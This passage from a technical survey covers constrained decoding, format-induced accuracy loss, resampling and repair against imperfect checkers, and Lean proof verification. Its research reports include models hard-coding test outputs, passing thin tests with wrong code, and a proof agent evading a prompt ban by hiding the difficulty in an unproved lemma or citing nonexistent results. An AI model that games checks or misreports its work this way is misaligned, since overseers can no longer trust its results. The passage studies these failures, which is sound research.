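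*Sequential Monte Carlo* methods generate several outputs in parallel and give each a weight. At each step, they multiply an output's weight by the share of the model's probability that the mask leaves. They periodically copy outputs with high weights and drop those with low ones. In the five-bit example, an output that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four steps and ends at 1/16, while an output that starts with 1 keeps its full weight. *Importance sampling* uses the same weights but applies them only to finished outputs. Both methods approach the conditional distribution as the number of parallel outputs grows, but more outputs require more computation.

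All these methods repeat their work for every request, whereas SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, estimates h once for each combination of model and grammar. They generated 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask. For each token, they recorded the parser state, the lexer state, the token itself and whether the finished output was valid. A small statistical model learns from these records to predict the chance of finishing validly. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this prediction to the score of each allowed token. Outputs stay valid because the mask is still in place.

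On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with Mistral-7B as the generator, plain masking had an average divergence of 0.16 and took 3.0 seconds per output. ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar, had a divergence of 0.35 and took 16.6 seconds. SHIM with logistic regression, the simplest version to use all three inputs, had a divergence of 0.04 and took 2.5 seconds. It was probably faster than masking because it avoided openings that force a long ending. In a smaller test, Markov chain sampling was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM for each valid output, but that test did not measure the accuracy of Markov chain sampling.

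The parser's state only summarizes the text so far, and two texts with the same state may have different chances of ending in a valid output. SHIM came closer than masking to the conditional distribution on three of four database queries. On the fourth, the only one that combined two tables, its divergence was 0.38, compared with 0.25 for masking. ASAp was far slower, taking about 84 minutes to produce one output with the full grammar for such queries.

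*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of its sampling. For each training input, the model writes three outputs under the mask, and a search for high-probability outputs adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model, run without the mask, scores how probable each output is given the input and how probable the input is given the output. The second score is low for vague outputs that would fit any input. Training then raises the probability of outputs that score above the rest of their group. This training needs no correct answers, and afterwards the model generates only once per request.

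GrammarRL is not designed to reproduce the conditional distribution, so Tuccio and colleagues measured the quality of its outputs. Across three tasks and three model sizes, it beat masked generation that always takes the most probable token by an average of 9.8 points out of 100. With a one-billion-parameter model, GrammarRL scored 55.4 on translating English into written labels for signs, while plain masking scored 33.9. Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, with ten parallel outputs each, scored 30.2 and 23.6. On finding names in news text, sequential Monte Carlo matched GrammarRL at about 58, and on classifying scientific abstracts, importance sampling scored 44.2 to GrammarRL's 40.0. The versions of these sampling methods that Tuccio and colleagues tested also rewarded faithfulness to the source text, so the scores do not isolate the effect of correcting for masking. GrammarRL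 also requires new training for each new grammar.

### The format tax

Since 2024, researchers have reported that models solve fewer problems when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. The distortion of probabilities seemed to explain this, and much of the later work tried to repair the decoder. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether the decoder caused the drop. They gave six open and four closed models problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, along with writing tasks. The models answered freely, after a prompt requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, or after the same prompt with a mask enforcing the format.

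The open models solved 61.5% of the reasoning problems when they answered freely, 57.3% when prompted to use a specific format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced that format. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The effect was already present with the prompt alone in 36 of these, and appeared only with the mask in the other three. In some cases, masking still reduced accuracy further. For SmolLM3-3B on mathematics in JSON, it increased the accuracy loss from 11.9 to 22.8 points.

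Asking for a format seems to lower accuracy by changing how much reasoning the model writes down. The formatted answers were usually shorter than the free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Where the length changed most in either direction, more than 40% of the previously correct answers became wrong. This pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

The four closed models did better. GPT-5-nano, the oldest, lost 5.2 points when the prompt specified a format and 8.0 with masking. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost nothing when the prompt specified a format, and they often gained on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this came from special training or general ability, but the results show that the loss is avoidable.

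GPT-5.4-nano became much less accurate when a mask enforced a format other than JSON. On mathematics in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points with the mask, but by less than three with the same prompts and no mask. Under the mask, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation, probably because its training in structured output had covered mainly JSON. The older GPT-5-nano handled the same masked prompts well.

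### When masking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking by itself never makes a model less accurate, provided that the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof looks at the right answer, A, after some fixed piece of reasoning. At each token of A, let Z be the share of the model's probability that lies on allowed tokens. The mask removes the rest and divides by Z, so

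P_masked(A) = P(A) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

No Z is greater than 1, so masking cannot lower the probability of A. It raises that probability if it blocks any token that the model might have written along the way. Masking also cannot make A less likely when the software always takes the most probable token, because if the mask allows that token, it remains the most probable.

The experiment used eleven open models, one of which only extracted answers from the others' text. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The first mask enforced only the JSON format around the answer, and the second also required the answer to have exactly four letters. After free reasoning, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% both without a mask and with the first mask, and 71.0% with the second. For the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya".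 The second mask forced it to add a fourth letter, and it wrote the correct answer, "oyaa".

Masking never lowered any model's average score on this task, on a longer version with eight names, or on a set of school arithmetic problems. Some gains were very large, such as Gemma2-9B's rise from 0% to 86.7% on the arithmetic problems when it had to reason and answer inside JSON. But almost none of its unmasked outputs parsed, and Nguyen and colleagues counted an unparsable output as wrong even if it contained the right answer. They also counted correct JSON as wrong if the model had wrapped it in Markdown's code-block marks, which many applications accept.

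The five-bit example is consistent with the proof. If the right answer is 10000, its probability is 1/32 with or without a mask, because the mask blocks nothing on the way to it. Masking gives the invalid strings' combined probability of 15/32 to 00000. Resampling until an output is valid follows the conditional distribution instead, which gives 10000 a probability of 1/17, nearly twice as much. Masking is therefore no worse than accepting the model's first unmasked output, but it can be worse than resampling. If the right answer is 00000, masking is far more likely to produce it than either alternative.

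The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer. A partial type checker that blocks correct programs violates this assumption, and so does a mask that forbids code fences around JSON when the application would have accepted them. Whether the assumption holds also depends on how researchers score outputs. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers they found in malformed outputs, so under their scoring a mask can remove outputs that would have counted as correct.

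In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models and scored their answers with and without requiring usable JSON. When all right answers counted, accuracy was 19.7% if the prompt asked for JSON without a mask, and 11.0% with masking. When only right answers in usable JSON counted, the figures were 12.0% and 11.0%, so most of the apparent loss consisted of right answers in malformed outputs.

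The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays the same. A mask that also constrains the reasoning, for example by requiring it to appear in a JSON field, can change the steps the model writes and therefore its answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is then unpredictable. They found that forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics but lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

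One result fits neither account easily. Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries in JSON. Every output satisfied the schema both with and without a mask for it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. If a mask allows exactly what the schema allows, it should hardly affect a model whose outputs already satisfy the schema. Ray does not explain the drop. The engine may have blocked harmless formatting, such as the model's usual spacing or field order, much as banning a space before the equals sign ruined the TOML files.

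### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The practical remedy is to let the model reason freely and impose the format only on the final answer. The reasoning is then the same with or without a mask, as the proof requires, and the format request is less likely to shorten it.

Software can do this with two calls, one that asks the question without mentioning a format and one that asks the model to convert its answer. For the open models in the format-tax experiments, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted call. It significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, but used about twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it wrote the formatted answer raised accuracy more, by an average of 9.2 points, but significantly worsened 11 combinations, mostly on logic puzzles.

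A model can also reason and format its answer in a single call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose In-Writing, which leaves the model unmasked until it produces a trigger token and then applies the mask to a short JSON answer. The model's end-of-text marker is a safer trigger than an opening brace, which can appear in the middle of the reasoning and cut it off. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama3-8B solved in each arrangement. In the two-call version, a larger model did the conversion.

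| Task | No mask | Mask throughout | Two calls | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Last letters of names | 41.9 | 28.0 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 1.0 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

The first column is low partly because an unmasked answer counted only if it followed a set phrase such as "answer is". In one case, the model correctly worked out that Bob was dancing with Helga but did not give the letter of that multiple-choice option. In-Writing then made it choose a letter, and it chose correctly. The masked ending added fewer than 15 tokens in the group's later experiments.

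Separating the two steps does not help every model. In those later experiments, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the four-name task when it reasoned inside masked JSON, scoring 79.6% compared with 76.4% for In-Writing. Separation also works less well when the format applies to the whole text rather than just a short answer at the end. When Qwen3-8B had to write essays and other prose directly in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 13.7 points. When it wrote the prose first and converted it in a second call, the score still fell by 6.1 points.

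## Resampling and repairing until the checker accepts

When a checker rejects a finished output, the software can try again, either from scratch or with the error message added to the prompt. With a sound checker, the only drawback of retrying is the extra time. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, its error rate limits accuracy however many times the software retries, and for a weak model that limit can be low.

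### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

*Rejection sampling* draws whole outputs until one passes the checker. Let p be the model's accuracy on the problem, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f its false positive rate. A draw is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, so the acceptance rate is

s = pt + (1 − p)f.

If each try is accepted with probability s, the software makes one try and starts over with probability 1 − s. The expected number of tries, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − s)E, so E = 1/s. With a perfect checker, a model that is right 5% of the time needs 20 tries on average. A checker that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one raises the average to 40 and does no other harm.

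*Best-of-N* samples a fixed number of outputs, N, scores each with the checker and returns the one with the highest score. It suits checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the N samples can be generated in parallel.

If each draw is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of N draws is right, called *coverage*, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coverage approaches 1 as N grows for any p above zero, which explains much of the enthusiasm for resampling. But a system releases only one answer, so it needs a way to pick one from the draws. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage reaches 98%, while the accuracy of picking the most common answer stays near 43%.

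### The precision of accepted answers

Dividing the probability of a right and accepted draw by the acceptance rate gives the precision:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). For a model with p = 0.30, precision is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.035), or about 90%. For a model with p = 0.05, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 51%.

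The number of tries does not appear in the formula because the draws are independent. An answer accepted on the two-hundredth try is exactly as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. More tries only make it more likely that the software releases an answer, as the table shows for p = 0.05.

| Tries allowed | At least one right answer drawn | Right answer released | Wrong answer released | Nothing released |
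|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.9% | 31.3% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |

To reach 90% precision with this model, the designer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. When problems differ in difficulty, more tries can lower precision across the set. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. After one try at each, 90% of the accepted answers are right, as before. If the software keeps trying until the checker accepts, every problem the model can't solve eventually yields a wrong answer that passes, and precision falls to 30%.

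Real models fall between these cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar calculated a lower figure, 61%, from the measured success rates for each problem, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker and the much larger test suites of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the standard for correctness. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from most models. For a task to return the positive numbers in a list, CodeGen-6B generated a program that also converted each number to an integer. The program passed the original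 tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the extended tests, which included fractions.

Models that were less accurate on a single try had a larger share of wrong programs among those the checker accepted. This limits how much resampling can help a weak model. If a strong model's accuracy on a single try is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct, the weak model cannot match it with any number of tries. Several of the models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

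The group then penalized errors. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and finding no accepted program within K tries scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best K was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in this test, even though the tries carried no penalty.

A simplified calculation with the group's figures for Llama 3.1 8B shows why. About 58% of the tasks are easy for this model, which solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first try gives an accepted correct program with probability 56% and an accepted wrong one with probability 11%. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. On the second try, these probabilities are 26% and 19%, and on the third they are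 15% and 21%. If an accepted wrong program loses as many points as a correct one earns, the software should stop after two tries. If it loses ten times as many, even the first try loses points on average.

For some models, including the Code Llama family, wrong acceptances rose more slowly with the number of tries, K, so the best K was higher when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

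The ceiling follows from arithmetic and holds for models of any age, but the measurements depend on the models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar repeated the comparison in 2026 and added a third collection, CodeContests, but the replication partly reuses the same samples. Its most capable model on HumanEval is again GPT-4o, so it does not show how current models behave.

Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the tests rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This can be consistent with the opposite trend in Stroebl and colleagues' results, because they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. A model that is right 10% of the time with a false positive rate of 1.5% has a precision of 88%, while one that is right 90% of the time with a rate of 31% has a precision of 97%. Strong models probably make fewer crude mistakes,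 so more of their remaining mistakes are subtle enough to pass incomplete tests. The false positive rate therefore depends on both the model and the checker, and a designer has to measure it again after changing the model. The worked example exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models by holding the rate at 5% for all of them.

The extended tests can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs from a different experiment that had passed a basic test suite but failed a more thorough one. The audit confirmed only 47.6% of them as wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code, an invalid input or a time limit. Stroebl and colleagues had dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks on which the extra tests rejected every program that passed the basic ones, but that rule misses tests that reject only some correct programs,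 so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher than they measured.

Checkers for larger tasks have the same problem. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that the builders of a benchmark for coding agents found 28 defects in their own checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the builders had first blamed the model. The imbalance may be partly because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

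### Scores and thresholds

When a checker returns a score, the designer also chooses a threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers both f and t. The checker's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots t against f over all thresholds. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N on a given question depends only on this curve and on p.

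As the threshold rises, t and f usually both shrink towards zero, and the outcome depends on the ratio between them, which is the slope m of the curve at its origin. Accuracy then approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

For p = 0.05, a slope of 20 gives 51% and a slope of 100 gives 84%. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that each loosening of the threshold lets in a worse mix of answers than the last, rejection sampling does at least as well for the same average number of draws. It can stop as soon as one answer scores well and use the saved draws on runs that start badly. However, its running time is unpredictable and it is hard to run in parallel. If the curve is not concave, the highest scores may go to wrong answers, and increasing N can then make best-of-N worse, a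 case of overoptimisation.

Trials with few draws cannot show where the limit lies, because their accuracy depends on the lenient end of the curve, while accuracy with many draws depends on the strict end. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B solve school arithmetic problems and used two larger models as checkers. The checkers did equally well with few draws, but one did clearly better than the other with more.

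Checking each answer several times does not reliably help either. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, the vote accepted 5.2% more wrong answers and only 2.6% more right ones, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

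### Sending the error message back

Most checkers can give a reason for a rejection, such as a line number or a failed test. A *repair loop* adds this message to the prompt and asks the model to correct its output. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an early general account. In its scheme, a language model proposes a plan and a set of "critics" tests it. Hard critics test correctness. For example, the program VAL checks whether each step of a plan is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may be language models. The feedback can be a bare request to try again, one error, a list of all errors or a suggested change. A controller merges the criticisms into the next prompt. The loop ends when the hard critics accept the plan or the loop reaches a set limit,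 which was ten rounds in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), a study of travel planning.

As with rejection sampling, sound critics guarantee that every plan the loop returns is valid under the critics' description of the world. Whether the loop finds a plan depends on the generator. GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of the tasks in Blocks World, a set of block-stacking puzzles. In a separate experiment, feedback from VAL brought accuracy to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the puzzles by renaming the objects and actions, the loop reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to correct.

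Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, its results got worse because it rejected correct colourings. The argument was based on models up to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and it no longer applies to current systems. Of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, all but 26 have been solved by at least one of 175 submitted agent systems, by Iyengar's count. Such agents usually run code and read the errors as they work, so the repair loop has held up better than the claim about planning. Compiler messages also helped in the Rust experiments described earlier.

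Repair changes the expected number of tries because each try depends on the previous one. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time on a fresh attempt and 40% of the time after reading an error message. With a perfect checker, it needs 1 + 0.95/0.4, or about 3.4, tries on average, compared with 20 if every attempt is fresh. If the message does not help, the model may repeat the same mistake until the budget runs out, and fresh attempts would have been better.

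Precision can also change from round to round. If a message includes a failed test's input and expected output, the model can hard-code that output and still be wrong on other inputs. A sound checker, such as a formal proof checker, can't be exploited this way. With unit tests, it is sensible to keep some tests out of the messages and run them only at the end.

### Going back part of the way

*Backtracking* erases the last part of the text and continues from there. It is a middle option between masking, which never revises a token, and resampling, which discards the whole output.

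A perfect prefix checker makes backtracking unnecessary, even on some very hard problems. In the knapsack problem, a generator can go through the numbers one at a time and use the checker to test whether a solution still exists with each number included and with it left out. For 100 numbers this takes at most 200 checks, compared with 2^100 possible selections, but the checker now has to do the NP-hard part of the work.

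Botta and colleagues also prove that the generator can be the obstacle. In their construction, a model writes D binary digits, and a string is valid if it contains an even number of ones. The model picks every digit but the last by a coin toss. It then picks the last digit to make the number of ones odd, unless the earlier digits match one secret string. Finding a valid output that this model can produce takes about 2^(D−1) calls, or about a million for 21 digits. A prefix checker that accounts only for the rule about ones would not help, because every unfinished string could still end with an even count, even though the model almost never writes that ending.

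Outside formal syntax, prefix checkers are usually trained models that make mistakes, so Botta and colleagues let the software backtrack. When the checker rejects the text so far, the software erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices and continues generating, up to a fixed number of corrections. Erasing several tokens helps because the mistake may come before the token that triggered the rejection. Choosing probable tokens keeps the text close to what the model has learned to continue. When CodeLlama wrote test cases for Python functions, this method was more accurate and efficient than resampling whole outputs or blocks, and it produced more varied outputs.

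Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse how small errors in a step-by-step checker accumulate. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The software applies the correction for masking described earlier, but uses the checker's estimate of the chance of finishing validly instead of the true chance. If the estimate is 10% too high after every *a*, the software picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is barely noticeable in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 letters contains about 5,238 *a*'s, while a correct sampler would give 5,000, usually within 100 either way. Almost no output of that length resembles a typical draw from the conditional distribution, even though no estimate was off by more than 10%.

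The VGB algorithm adds random backtracking. Let V(x) be the checker's estimate for the text x. At each step the algorithm either adds a token v, with weight P(v | x) · V(xv), or deletes the last token, with weight V(x). If V is too high for some text, the algorithm both enters and backs out of that text more often, and the two errors cancel over a long run. If the check on finished outputs is exact and every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the distribution of finished outputs comes as close as desired to the conditional distribution.

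The number of steps grows with the square of the text's length or faster, so a text of 1,000 tokens could take a million steps or more. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first finished text, which is faster but gives up the guarantee. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases, VGB came closer than forward-only sampling to the correct distribution of lengths, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The two methods showed no clear difference on the distribution of data types.

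### Choosing between resampling, masking and repair

Masking is the better choice when a fast, exact prefix checker exists and the software can access the model's probabilities. It matters most when valid outputs are rare, as in the SQLite test mentioned earlier, where resampling would take about 250 tries for each valid output.

Resampling works well when the acceptance rate is high. At 50%, it takes two tries on average. It needs only a checker for finished outputs, works with commercial models that return only text, and preserves the model's distribution conditioned on acceptance. When each check is slow, as with a long test suite, candidates can first be ranked by a score that is quick to compute, so that the most promising are tested first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* treats this problem formally.

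Repair suits long outputs with local errors, such as a program with one wrong function call, because resampling would discard the parts that were already right. It requires specific error messages from the checker and a model that can act on them. A coding system can use token masking to enforce the format of each tool call, send failed tests back to the model for repair, and resample after a few failed repairs.

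When only one attempt is allowed, an unsound checker may do more harm than good. Iyengar studied a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues on its first attempt. Filtering those attempts through a model that judged the patches lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Scoring by issues resolved treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. Where a wrong patch does damage, a strict filter may be worth using even on a single attempt.

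## Proof checkers, and whether the right statement was proved

Incomplete unit tests accept some wrong programs, which limits how much retrying can help. Proof assistants come much closer to being sound because they check every step of a mathematical proof. Language models now use one of them, Lean, to settle questions that had been open for decades. But Lean checks a proof against a statement written in its own formal language, so a correct proof passes even if that statement isn't the one the user meant to prove. In the summer of 2026, users also found bugs in Lean itself that let false proofs through.

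### Untrusted search and a trusted kernel

Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking. For example, a proof that some whole number has the square 49 consists of the number 7 and evidence that 7 × 7 = 49.

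People rarely write such objects by hand. They write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which Lean's front end runs to build the proof object. Tactics may contain bugs or come from a language model without affecting soundness, because the finished object serves as a certificate, and a small program called the *kernel* rechecks each of its steps by fixed rules. During the work, an author can fill gaps with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts provisionally, but a finished proof must contain no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard ones.

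Proof checkers give a stronger guarantee than any other kind of checker. A single Lean proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test suite covers only the inputs someone chose.

Formal proofs used to take years of human work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-generated Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines produced in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, with a Lean proof. The proof shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" when an outside force acts on the fluid.

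People can trust such a proof without reading its 13 million lines, but someone other than its producer should compile it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, an outside expert whom Anthropic asked to look at the Fermat proof quickly ran out of memory when trying to compile it. Compiling it required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

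### The AlphaProof Nexus loop

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that looks for new proofs directly in Lean. An agent starts from a file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show what the language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may edit. Between one pair, it can add definitions, helper lemmas (smaller results used along the way) and proof steps. Between another pair, it can choose a value, such as "true" or "false" for a yes-or-no question, but it cannot change the rest of the theorem.

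The model makes one edit at a time. After each edit, Lean compiles the file, and the software passes any error messages back to the model. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session continues from that file. A separate tool, SafeVerify, compares the file with the original theorem and looks for tricks such as an added axiom. If the file fails this check, the software restores the previous version.

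The full version of the system adds AlphaProof, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, to this repair loop to try to prove or disprove the individual gaps. It also has several agents share a pool of partial proofs. Lean reports only whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper model ranks the partial proofs by how promising they look, and the agents build mostly on the highest-ranked ones. A bad ranking can waste time but cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

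The group ran the full version on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, stopping after 3,000 sessions on each. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the 344 failures. The basic loop, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, later solved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest. Two smaller Gemini models solved none of them in the same loop.

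Some of the formal statements were flawed. Erdős problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, both using only the digits 0 and 1. It asks whether the set of such sums has positive density, meaning roughly that it makes up a fixed share of all whole numbers. The agent found a proof for a Lean version that used "natural density", which exists only if this share approaches a fixed value as one counts higher. The intended question was about "lower density", which always exists. After experts corrected the statement, the agent solved it again, and the same happened with part of problem 741. In a separate project on a list of problems by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. The agent proved the intended result only after a numerical search supplied a candidate counterexample.

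When an agent attempts many hard problems, translation errors are more common among the problems it solves than among all those it attempts. An agent that fails on 97% of problems may still solve most of those that a translation error has made easy. The group therefore had experts compare each solved statement with the original conjecture.

For a second test, Gemini translated 492 conjectures from the *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the formal definition gave the sequence's known first terms. This guards against a wrong definition of the sequence but not a wrong statement of the conjecture. The agent proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproven.

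The group also examined the agent's best partial proofs of problems it failed to solve. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt forbade this. In other cases, it left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result when no such result existed. A human reader might have accepted either of these in a proof written in prose, but in Lean the remaining `sorry` shows that the proof is unfinished.

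### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post on Xena gives a two-line Lean version that covers all natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake in stating the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction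 of this kind, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on a public checking site accepted the proof.

Accidental errors of this kind are common in the collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, some of them about unguarded subtraction or about division by zero, which Lean defines as zero. Many warnings may be harmless, and the versions overlap, so the count is not an error rate. But 398 warnings came with mechanical confirmation of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, which make a theorem trivial because anything follows from them.

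In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 published proofs from two AI provers and found no `sorry` and no suspicious axioms. But a text-similarity score flagged 15.2% of the formal statements in one test set as not matching the original problems. Text similarity is a crude measure of meaning, but experts in an earlier study found a similar rate of mismatches.

A person can often check whether the right statement was proved by reading the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. But some statements depend on a lot of code. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, most of them written by AI, and nobody is known to have checked them all carefully.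 The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because if one group on the list had been defined wrongly, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false. This argument does not work for a theorem that a wrong definition would make easier to prove.

Readers may also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI described the files only as accompanying code and did not claim that they proved every main theorem.

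Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this is true of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. An AI system asked to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can repair a gap or take another route without saying so. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that every step of the written proof is correct. The three authors also prove that resolving all ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text perfectly, though experts can still check a particular statement.

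### Specifications that a trivial program satisfies

The same gap arises when people use proofs to check software. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

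*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's chief architect, describes a more realistic case. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both just copy their input would also satisfy that theorem. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which is separate evidence that it compresses.

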